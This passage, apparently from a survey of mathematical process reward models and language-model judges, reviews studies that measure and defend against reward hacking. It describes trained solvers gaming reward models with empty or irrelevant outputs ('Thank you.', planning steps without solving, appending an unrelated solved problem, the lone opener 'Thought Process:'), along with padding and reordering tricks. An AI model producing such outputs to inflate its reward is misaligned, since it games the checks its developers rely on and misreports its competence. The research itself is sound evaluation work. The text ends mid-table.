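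Even with the same PRM and the same problems, training could expose a weakness that a static test misses. The static test averages score changes over solutions that GPT-4o has rewritten in its usual prose. GRPO favors whatever scores highest, so extreme cases matter more than the average. As a rough illustration, suppose that rewordings of one solution change Skywork's score by a normally distributed amount, with the table's mean of −0.02 and standard deviation of 0.05. The average rewording would lower the score slightly, but the best of 1,000 would raise it by about 0.14. The table's standard deviation measures variation between solutions rather than between rewordings of one solution, so 0.14 is not an estimate for any actual PRM. Training also repeats the selection at every update, and the solver can drift into styles that are absent from natural traces and from the PRM's training data.

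The type of edit also matters. Zheng and colleagues warn in their survey that models trained on PRM scores can learn to write verbose, empty steps. In the static test, however, redundant words slightly lowered scores. Both can be true, because adding words to an existing step is a different change from adding new steps.

### Other PRMs and larger solvers

Several groups have seen solvers exploit other PRMs. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B PRM on PRM800K, the human-labeled steps from Lightman and colleagues' study. They then trained three solvers on about 8,000 problems of moderate to high difficulty, with the PRM as the only reward. For comparison, they trained the same solvers with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the MATH-500 accuracy of the best saved version from each run.

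| Solver | Untrained | Trained on PRM scores | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.4% | 75.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 71.8% | 81.8% | 79.4% |

For a while, then, PRM scores were as useful as an answer key. This would be unlikely if the PRM responded only to fluency, although developers would still need some known answers to tell which saved version is best.

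Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually went wrong. In one, at step 270, the PRM's reward rose while accuracy dropped sharply. The solver had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. These outputs look nothing like mathematical reasoning, so a preference for that style cannot explain their high scores. Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's architecture, which scores each step from the text up to that point and so cannot take into account that no solution follows.

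How soon this happens depends on how the training procedure combines step scores. The run that lasted until training step 270 gave most weight to the lowest step score. When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores instead, training collapsed at training step 25. In a sample solution, the steps that planned the work scored higher than those that carried it out, and solvers trained on the sum learned to plan without solving.

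Other PRMs have similar weaknesses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit two of them. Some of its high-scoring outputs began a correct derivation but never completed it. In *ScalePRM* (2025), solvers failed the assigned problem, then appended an unrelated problem that was already solved. This earned the full reward, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to near zero.

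Adding a reward for correct answers on some problems can make training more stable, as it did when Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for a tenth of the problems. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for PRM scores alone and 48.3% for correct answers alone. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, however, supplying the same proportion of answers made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B start exploiting one PRM earlier.

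These results show that larger solvers can also raise their PRM scores while failing at the task, and that this happens with other PRMs. They do not replicate the 43% figure, because none of these groups reworded a trained solver's output and scored it again. Most of the exploits consist of missing or irrelevant content, which a person would notice after reading a few samples. Complete, polished but wrong solutions, like those in the Skywork run, are harder to catch.

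Some newer PRMs write an explanation before giving a verdict, which might make them harder to exploit. Agrawal and colleagues compared two of these with the Qwen PRM on PRMBench, which tests verdicts on individual steps.

| PRM | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Both newer PRMs catch more wrong steps but reject more right ones. The comparison doesn't show how either would fare as a training reward.

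### Fluency or leniency

In a lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Tiwari and colleagues write that current PRMs act more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers. If so, two equally fluent solutions should get similar scores even when one contains an error. The 7B Skywork PRM comes close to this when the error is an inserted assumption. The Qwen PRM does not fit this pattern, since it heavily marked down both inserted assumptions and changed numbers.

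The small effect of rewording does not show whether process reward models respond to fluency or correctness, because GPT-4o's versions are presumably as fluent as the originals. A fluency detector and a perfect verifier would both give the originals and the reworded versions similar scores. A researcher could distinguish the two by comparing the scores of correct solutions in broken prose with those of polished solutions that contain errors, but PRM-BiasBench includes no edit that makes a solution less fluent.

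Agrawal and colleagues give a partly different explanation, that PRMs are too lenient. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive, because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps. A PRM trained on such labels with cross-entropy tends to score uncertain steps too high. Agrawal and colleagues regard a preference for fluent text as one result of this imbalance, but a lenient PRM could accept a wrong step in any style. The 73.1% figure comes from one dataset, so it is only indirect evidence about PRMs trained on other data.

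To make the Qwen PRM less lenient, they trained it further to rank a right step above a wrong one in the same context. The share of wrong steps it accepted on PRMBench fell from 69% to 47%. A solver trained on the new scores reached 42.5% on GSM8K, up from 31.2%, but only 15.8% on MATH-500, up from 14.2%. Leniency therefore seems to have caused some of the damage. However, many of the "wrong" steps in this training were correct steps that came too early in the solution, so the PRM may also have learned to judge whether steps came in the right order.

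Leniency also fits the Qwen PRM's perfect score for an empty opener better than fluency does. The label "fluency detector" fits the 1.5B Skywork PRM best, but even there Tiwari and colleagues attribute less than half of the gain to style. A further control would rewrite the untrained solver's solutions in the trained solver's style without changing the reasoning. If style alone adds 0.169 to the score, the rewritten solutions should score about that much higher. Repeating this with several rewriters would show whether the result depends on GPT-4o's particular way of rewriting. Training other solvers on the same problems with a reward for correct answers, and testing all the solvers on problems they can sometimes solve, would show how much accuracy is lost by training on the PRM's scores instead.

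*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) includes several controls of this kind in an experiment outside mathematics. The 4B models had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that decided the outcome. A program can identify these features exactly, so the researchers could compute the true quality of every explanation throughout training. They trained some models on this exact score and others on deliberately defective versions of it.

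Before training, the explanations had an average exact score of 0.731 on rules held out from training. Training on the exact score raised this to 0.871. One defective version of the score ignored superfluous features. Models trained on that version reached 0.940 on it, but their exact score fell to 0.667. They had begun to cite about eight features, in one example where only three mattered. Their explanations stayed ordinary in length, so a length check would have missed the problem.

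Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each scoring method before any training. They gave it pairs of explanations of known quality, including padded and incomplete ones, and counted how often it scored the worse one higher, with ties counting half. The rate was 21% for the defective method that ignored superfluous features. This test, combined with a short pilot run and whether the method tended to score too high or too low, predicted what kind of failure training would produce but did not reliably predict how large the damage would be.

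A static test can therefore reveal problems that would arise in training, but only if it includes the kinds of output that training is likely to produce. None of PRM-BiasBench's eight edits cuts a solution down to its opening sentence. One such example would have exposed the Qwen PRM's weakness before the solver learned to exploit it.

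## Process reward models when steps are added, reordered or made to sound certain

The wording edits in PRM-BiasBench all stay inside a step. EST-PRM, a stress test by Shihab and colleagues (2026), adds redundant steps, reorders steps, or opens each step with a phrase such as "clearly", always keeping the final answer. Adding and reordering steps distorted the scores of most PRMs in the test, while confident phrases barely affected them. However, the effect of added steps depends heavily on how the step scores are combined, and Shihab and colleagues averaged them, which the developers of at least two of these PRMs do not do.

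### Three edits that keep the answer

Shihab and colleagues collected 5,000 traces on problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench, and kept 4,687 after discarding invalid or unreadable ones. To produce wrong traces, they prompted a language model to put one subtle error near the middle, carry it through to a wrong answer, and keep the original style, formatting and tone. This is a useful control because a PRM that responded only to fluency could not distinguish these wrong traces from the right ones.

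They then made three kinds of edit:

- Step inflation inserts restatements from a few templates, such as "Let me restate what we have so far" followed by a paraphrase.
- Reordering moves steps that do not depend on each other. A program tracks variables so that no step uses x before another step defines it. Some edits reverse the order, while others move the step that the PRM scores highest to the front or the back.
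- Confidence markers open every step with one of seven phrases, including "Clearly," "Trivially," and "By definition,".

Expert annotators reviewed 500 of the traces without knowing which edit each had received or how the PRMs had scored it. They checked that the answer was the same and that the edit had introduced no new mistake, and Shihab and colleagues removed any trace that a majority rejected. Before this filtering, annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered traces invalid. Some invalid reorderings probably remain, because the review covered only a sample and tracking variables does not catch a phrase like "this total" that now comes before the total. A PRM should give those traces lower scores.

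Even a valid edit may change more than style. In the example from Shihab and colleagues, the original trace opens with "First, a = 2·3 = 6" and continues with "Independently, b = 5 − 1 = 4". The reordered version puts the "Independently" step before the "First" step. The mathematics is still correct, but the text no longer makes sense as a sequence. In the confidence version, b equals 4 "by definition", although the 4 comes from a subtraction. In one of the restatement templates, the writer promises to "verify the current state" but only repeats it.

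Whether a redundant step is a fault depends on the convention. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an error that a PRM should catch, because it wastes computation and makes the solution harder to follow, even though it doesn't harm correctness. EST-PRM draws a fifth of its traces from that benchmark but treats added redundancy as harmless. By PRMBench's standard, a PRM should lower its score for a padded trace.

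### Two measures that can disagree

EST-PRM measures the damage from an edit in two ways. The inflation rate is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. The correlation loss compares how well scores track correctness before and after the edit:

Δρ = ρ(before) − ρ(after)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between a trace's score and whether the trace is correct. It is 0 if the scores have no linear relationship with correctness and 1 if they have a perfect positive one.

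If an edit adds 0.2 to every score, many traces count as inflated, but right traces are still as far above wrong ones as before and the correlation does not change. Random changes that average zero do the opposite, since they leave the mean score alone but blur the difference between right and wrong. If those changes have variance σ² and are unrelated to the original scores and to correctness, then:

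ρ(after) = ρ(before) / √(1 + σ² / Var(R))

where Var(R) is the variance of the original scores.

The correlation loss shows what happens when every trace gets the same edit. Developers also need the inflation rate, because they often use a PRM to choose among candidates that differ in style. If one wrong answer is padded and the others are not, inflation can give it the highest score, even when padding every trace would not lower the correlation.

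The inflation rate is hard to compare across PRMs because it depends on the relative increase in score. A rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, while the larger rise from 0.85 to 0.93 does not. A trace that already scores above 0.91 cannot count, because scores stop at 1. The rate therefore mostly describes low-scoring traces and tends to be higher for a PRM that gives many low scores.

### Results for five PRMs and a critic

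Shihab and colleagues tested five models as process reward models. For comparison, they prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a strict reviewer and give each whole trace a score of 1 or 0. The table shows the correlation before any edit and the loss from each edit, with the inflation rate in parentheses.

| Model | Before | Steps added | Steps reordered | Confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
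| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 (22.4%) | 0.152 (32.8%) | 0.011 (6.5%) |
| Qwen PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 (47.6%) | 0.035 (21.5%) | 0.015 (13.9%) |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 (11.8%) | 0.115 (30.2%) | 0.020 (9.5%) |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 (38.8%) | 0.049 (15.1%) | 0.010 (8.1%) |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 (1.9%) | −0.014 (1.4%) | 0.002 (2.8%) |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

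Confidence markers lowered no model's performance by more than 0.020. This fits the Qwen PRM's results on PRMBench, where Song and colleagues found that it did better on errors stated with high confidence than on any other type. But the markers still raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% on 13.9% of traces. Opening every step with a stock phrase is also a crude way to imitate confidence, so reasoning that sounds confident throughout might have a larger effect.

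Structural edits did more damage, but the worst one differed between PRMs. Reordering steps reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by two fifths and was also the worst edit for Skywork. Adding steps was worst for the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs. The Qwen PRM had twice Math-Shepherd's inflation rate when steps were added but a smaller correlation loss, so the two PRMs would rank in opposite orders on these measures.

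RLHFlow's apparent robustness in the table is weak evidence, because its scores had little connection to correctness even before the edits. The critic's small losses are stronger evidence of robustness, but the Qwen PRM was still the better detector, with scores that correlated more strongly with correctness after every edit. The margin was narrowest when steps were added, at 0.345 to 0.330.

It is unclear which model the Skywork row describes. EST-PRM lists a Skywork PRM with 8 billion parameters, but the 8B model in Skywork's release notes is a chat model built on Llama 3.1, not one of the PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested. A slip in the name would be harmless, but if Shihab and colleagues fitted a scoring adapter to the chat model, we can learn little from the row about Skywork's actual PRMs.

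### Why averaging rewards padding

Suppose a trace has n steps with an average score of m, and an edit adds k restatements with an average score of a. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is:

(n·m + k·a) / (n + k)

Subtracting m gives the change:

k / (n + k) × (a − m)

The mean step score rises exactly when the restatements score higher on average than the original steps. Five steps averaging 0.6 and five restatements at 0.9 give (3.0 + 4.5) / 10 = 0.75, a rise of 25% with no new reasoning. Restatements can easily score high because they only repeat what the trace has already established. A PRM also cannot penalize redundancy that it fails to recognize. On PRMBench's test for redundant steps, the Qwen PRM scored 49.0, compared with 80.2 for people and about 50 for random guessing on the benchmark as a whole.

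The formula also explains why padding did more damage on GSM8K, whose traces are shorter. Five extra steps make up half of a ten-step trace but only a quarter of a twenty-step one.

Math-Shepherd scored the restatements slightly below the original steps, so its average trace score fell by 0.027. Its correlation with correctness still fell by a third. Dilution alone cannot explain that drop. If restatements made up the same share of every trace and all got the same score, each new trace score would be a fixed fraction of the old one plus a constant, and the correlation would not change. So either the share of restatements or their scores must vary between traces in a way that does not track correctness, or the restatements must change how the PRM scores the steps after them. Extra text by itself is not the cause, because plain filler lowered the correlation by only 0.012, less than a tenth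 of the loss from restatements.

Other aggregation rules give different results. In the next table, a trace has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.6. The edit inserts five restatements, each scored 0.9, somewhere before the last step. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, which corrects the product for length.

| Rule | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
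| Mean | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last step | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.039 | 0.023 |

The padding raises only the two kinds of mean. It lowers the product, and it cannot raise the minimum unless the restatements lead the PRM to give the weakest original step a higher score.

Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for all five PRMs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* lists the last step's score, the product and the minimum as the common rules for combining step scores, and does not mention the mean. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen PRM, multiply its step scores, and Wang and colleagues take Math-Shepherd's minimum. The 47.6% therefore describes the Qwen PRM under a rule that its developers did not use. It does not contradict Tiwari and colleagues' finding that the same PRM is insensitive to verbosity, because they took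 the minimum and added words inside existing steps. The padded traces could be rescored under the minimum using the step scores that the PRM has already produced.

Changing the rule for combining step scores does not help if the scores themselves respond to length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating their text or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them wordily, and the PRM they tested consistently scored the longer versions higher. Lengthening the lowest-scoring step in a trace would therefore raise the minimum score too. Tiwari and colleagues' two PRMs showed no such preference, so this weakness seems to vary between PRMs.

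Padding does not raise the product, but deleting a step can, even if the argument needs that step. If the other scores stay fixed, deleting a step that scores s divides the product by s, which raises it whenever s is below 1. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a trace with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, whose product rises from 0.45 to 0.65 when the third step is deleted. The minimum rises only if the deleted step had the single lowest score.

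In practice the PRM also rescores the remaining steps, and a gap in the argument may lower their scores enough to cancel the gain. To measure the net effect, Zheng took pools of 32 solutions per problem, replaced one solution in each pool with a copy of another with one step removed, and recorded whether the top-ranked solution changed. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, it changed more often under the product than under the minimum or the last-step rule, by about 10 and 13 percentage points on average. For the Qwen PRM, it changed only one or two points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The new choice is not necessarily worse, because the shortened solution usually keeps its final answer.

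### Why order matters more for some PRMs

Reordering would not change the mean if each step kept its score, so every change in this test must come from the PRM scoring steps differently in their new positions.

Shihab and colleagues attribute Math-Shepherd's result to noise unrelated to correctness, the case covered by the square-root formula above. For the correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would need a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the original scores. But they also report that scores drifted upward for wrong traces and stayed roughly the same for right ones. Noise unrelated to correctness would have affected both groups alike, so their explanation does not fit what they report.

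A more likely explanation lies in what the scores measure. Math-Shepherd's PRM estimates, at each step, the chance of reaching the right answer from there. Suppose a perfect estimator of this kind gives 0.9 before an error and 0.1 from the error onward. A five-step trace with an error in step 3 gets 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.42. If the faulty step can be moved to the end, the first four steps get 0.9 and the last gets 0.1, which raises the mean to 0.74. A correct trace gets 0.9 at every step in either order. Reordering would then raise the mean scores of wrong traces and leave those of correct traces unchanged, which is the pattern Shihab and colleagues describe, even if the PRM did not respond to style.

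The dependency check limits such moves, because later steps in these wrong traces often build on the error. However, one of the reordering strategies has a similar effect: it moves the highest-scoring step to the front, which leaves the weaker ones for later. Moving that step to the back does the reverse. The explanation also fits the differences between models. Skywork's PRMs also estimate the chance of success, whereas the Qwen PRM judges whether each step is correct, and reordering affected it much less.

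Using the last step's score would test this. That score is based on the whole trace, so a perfect estimator would give the same score for any valid order, and any remaining change would show sensitivity to presentation. The last step's score also suits these PRMs better. Zhang and colleagues argue against multiplying estimates of future success or taking their minimum, because each estimate already reflects the steps before it. When they compared the three common rules for choosing among answers, the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on labels that estimate future success, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model.

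### Three simple defenses

Shihab and colleagues tested three ways to catch edited traces without retraining the PRM. They ran the tests on Math-Shepherd and used 1,000 unedited traces to set the thresholds.

| Defense | Padded traces caught | Reordered traces caught | Unedited traces wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM combined with a critic | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
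| Length penalty | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

The best of the three defenses missed about four in five padded traces and two in three reordered ones. Some of the failures result from the formulas that define the defenses.

The combined defense takes the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores for an edited trace, and raises an alarm if that score exceeds the PRM's score for the original trace by a set margin. If the critic rejects the edited trace, the lower score is 0 and there is no alarm, so the critic can only cancel alarms. Ranking traces by the lower score would be more useful, because a padded wrong trace that the critic rejects would go to the bottom.

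Conformal abstention uses a sample of ordinary traces to decide which scores are unusual. Shihab and colleagues say it fails because the edited traces' scores stay within the normal range rather than rising above it. But their formula abstains when a score is unusually low, and these edits are a concern because they raise scores. A version that abstained on unusually high scores might do a little better, but padding that raises a bad trace's score from 0.60 to 0.75 would still leave it in the normal range.

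The length penalty subtracts 0.02 from the score for each step. In the earlier example, five added steps gain 0.15 and lose 0.10 to the penalty, so padding still raises the score by 0.05. The penalty would also subtract 0.40 from an unpadded twenty-step solution, and it doesn't penalize reordering, which leaves the number of steps unchanged.

The combined defense and the length penalty also compare each edited trace with its original. Shihab and colleagues had both versions because they made the edits themselves, but a developer who receives a padded trace from a model has no unpadded version to compare it with.

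## Language-model judges of answers and proofs

A judge usually has more information than a PRM. It can compare a final answer with the correct one, and it often has a marking scheme when it grades a proof. Several judges have still accepted a lone colon as a correct response, even though this information should leave little room for style. The evidence on full proofs is less clear because most studies of proof grading don't compare scores for the same proof before and after restyling.

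### Responses that contain no answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw each question, the model's response and a reference answer, then replied YES or NO, and each YES earned the model a reward. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge marked about 90% of its responses correct. The solver that Tiwari and colleagues trained on the Qwen PRM's scores collapsed to a similar opener.

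Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, pairing each one with every question in five test sets. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The last three were words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers instructed the general-purpose judges to reply NO to any unclear or incomplete solution, so every YES was a wrong acceptance.

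The table shows the percentage of wrong acceptances, averaged over the ten responses. "Mixed subjects" is a set of factual and commonsense questions, NaturalReasoning has open-ended ones, and the AIME problems date from 1983 to 2024. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
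| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |

Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed this, because Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with human graders on normal responses. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

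None of the ten responses has any substance, so any differences in how often a judge accepts them come from style. The next table shows the acceptance rates for five of them on the AIME problems.

| Response | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 95.1 | 17.9 | 3.9 | 56.2 |
| Comma | 92.8 | 46.2 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| "Thought process:" | 91.1 | 82.3 | 1.5 | 34.4 |
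| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 61.0 | 76.7 | 15.3 | 47.7 |
| "Solution" | 90.0 | 90.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |

Qwen2.5 72B is very sensitive to wording, accepting "Solution" five times as often as a blank response. Llama 3 70B accepts almost anything, and the longest opener lowers its acceptance rate. Claude 4 Sonnet accepts a blank response most often. Describing these judges as fooled by the language of reasoning therefore fits Qwen and GPT-4o but not Llama and Claude, whose main fault is that they approve responses with no content.

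Small changes in wording can also affect a judge's verdict. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their English openers and tried some of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" as a correct answer for 36.6% of questions, but "The solution" for 7.6%.

A program that rejects any response without an answer would stop all of these. It would not stop long responses that end in a wrong answer, but judges with a reference reject most of those.

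### Why a judge might ignore the response

Larger judges did not reliably do better. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest wrongly accepted answers least often, but its agreement with human graders was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.10). The rate of wrong acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

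Zhao and colleagues suggest that the large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. The average rate for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. They recommend leaving out the question when judging mathematics, but on open-ended tasks a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

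Another of their experiments fits this explanation, at least for the Qwen models. They had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the rate of wrong acceptance from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 22.1% to 51.6% on MATH, but barely changed it on AIME, from 3.9% to 4.2%. A judge that reasons step by step can solve the problem itself, and a 7B model can solve most GSM8K problems but few from AIME. But for Llama 3 8B, the same change roughly halved the rate on MATH.

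Self-solving cannot be the full explanation, though. In the main test, the judges replied with a single word, and Qwen2.5 72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of the AIME problems. It is unlikely to have solved that many without writing anything down. A simpler possibility is that the judge approves because the question appears next to its correct answer, regardless of who supplied that answer. Removing the question would prevent that too.

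Pairing the empty responses with wrong reference answers would help distinguish these explanations. A judge that solves the problem itself would then reply NO, because the reference would not match its own solution, while a judge that responds to the opener would still reply YES.

### Training on first sentences

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges, called Master-RMs. They started with an existing set of 160,000 responses labeled YES or NO. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one is a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labeled all 20,000 sentences NO, made sure none of the ten test responses was among them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

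The right comparison is with a judge that another group trained on only the original 160,000 examples. All three judges in the table below started from the same 7B model. VerifyBench is a public test of judges that are given a reference answer.

| | No extra training | 160,000 examples | With 20,000 first sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance, average | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong acceptance, highest | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
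| Kappa with human graders | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, VerifyBench | 89.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, VerifyBench-Hard | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training on the judging task, perhaps helped by a different prompt. The first sentences removed most of the rest, with no clear loss of accuracy. The labels for ordinary training came from Qwen2.5 72B, one of the judges most easily fooled by openers, but they were probably sound because the responses nearly always contained an answer.

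The 32B Master-RM did slightly worse than the 7B version, with an average rate of 0.8%, but was more accurate on VerifyBench-Hard, at 86.8%. Neither result shows how a Master-RM would judge a polished but wrong solution. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether phrases that usually come late in a trace, such as those announcing a check or a change of approach, could have a similar effect. Because every added example is a single sentence labeled NO, a judge could partly learn to reject short responses. Testing it on correct answers of one or two words would show whether this happened.

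### Proofs rewritten in one style

Grading a proof is harder than matching an answer, and style can influence the grade more. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a rewriting step that comes close to a restyling test. They run MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, and used this step when grading models' proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each.

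Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every proof before grading. Dekoninck and colleagues stated in the prompt that the purpose was to test whether graders favored certain writing styles, but they assigned only one style, "Accurate Writer", which is formal and concise, typesets all mathematics in LaTeX and never restates the problem. Gemini had to keep every claim, computation and justification, including any that seemed wrong. If a proof abandoned an approach halfway, the rewrite had to do the same in more formal language. Dekoninck and colleagues checked by hand that Gemini followed these rules reliably.

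This method carefully changes style without changing substance, but they used it to make the comparison between proofs fair, not to measure bias. They don't report any judge's scores for the same proofs before and after rewriting, so we don't know how sensitive their judges are to style.

Their results do show how judges behave when the proofs are all written in the same style. Three models graded the rewritten proofs, and human graders then reviewed every solution. The table shows the percentage of points each grader gave to proofs from three models.

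| Proofs by | Human review | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

Opus and Gemini both gave far too many points to the weakest set of proofs. Differences in style between the solvers cannot explain this, since Gemini had largely removed them by rewriting the proofs. The shared style might explain it, because formal, tidy prose may raise the score of a bad proof more than that of a good one. The Gemini judge, the most lenient of the three, may also have favored text that Gemini had written. Rewriting the same proofs in a plain or clumsy style, with a model that is not also a judge, would test both possibilities.

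GPT-5.4's near-perfect agreement with the human scores is also less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers could see the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every error.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that small phrasing flaws in the marking schemes were a major cause of disagreement between the automated grades and their own. Researchers testing the effect of style could therefore reword the marking scheme as well as the proof.

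### LaTeX and judges' scores

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of formatting without rewriting any proofs. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems. Experts, 48 in all, scored the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven judges scored the same proofs. They report that the scores from two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max (+0.169) and Llama 4 Maverick (+0.157), correlated positively with LaTeX density, which is how much of a proof's text is mathematical typesetting. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such correlation.

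The two positive correlations are statistically significant but small, accounting for 2–3% of the variation in scores. They could also arise without any bias. Proofs about differential equations probably contain more formulas than proofs in combinatorics, and the models were much better at differential equations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed every differential-equations problem but only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. Even a perfect judge would then give higher scores, on average, to LaTeX-heavy proofs. Rewriting avoids this problem because both versions contain the same proof.

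Statistical control for the quality of each proof would help. Write J for the judge's score, H for the human score and L for LaTeX density. The correlation between J and L among proofs of equal human score is roughly the partial correlation:

(r(J,L) − r(J,H) × r(L,H)) / √((1 − r(J,H)²) × (1 − r(L,H)²))

Suppose Qwen's scores correlate at 0.6 with the human scores. If LaTeX density correlates at 0.25 with the human scores, controlling for those scores would shrink Qwen's 0.169 correlation with LaTeX density to about 0.02, removing most of the apparent bias. If LaTeX density is uncorrelated with the human scores, the same control would raise the figure to 0.21. Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for human scores when they tested whether judges favor models from their own family, and found almost no such preference. They do not describe the same control for LaTeX.

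GPT-5.2 Pro graded the same proofs, so its result partly fills the gap. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with the human scores. If quality and LaTeX density had correlated at 0.25, and the judge's errors were unrelated to LaTeX, its scores should have correlated with LaTeX density at about 0.17, but they did not. So either LaTeX density has little to do with quality in these proofs, or GPT-5.2 Pro marks down LaTeX-heavy proofs. The simpler reading is that Qwen and Llama slightly prefer LaTeX, or something that goes with it.

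The judges' preference for LaTeX-heavy proofs is too weak to explain most of their errors. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as rewarding LaTeX that looks authoritative. But GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores did not rise with LaTeX density, passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

### Confident wording and professional formatting

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues rewrote pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and asked judges which was better. To test for confidence bias, they had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the wrong answer in assertive language ("It is definitively established that...") and the right one in hesitant language. To test for formatting bias, they gave the wrong answer LaTeX equations and step headings, while the right one was plain text. The confidence test used 500 pairs from questions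 about common misconceptions, and the formatting test used 500 from grade-school mathematics.

They compared an ordinary prompt with two remedies. One added a warning about the bias to the prompt. The other was self-critique, in which the judge checked its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decided again. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the right answer.

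| Test | Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
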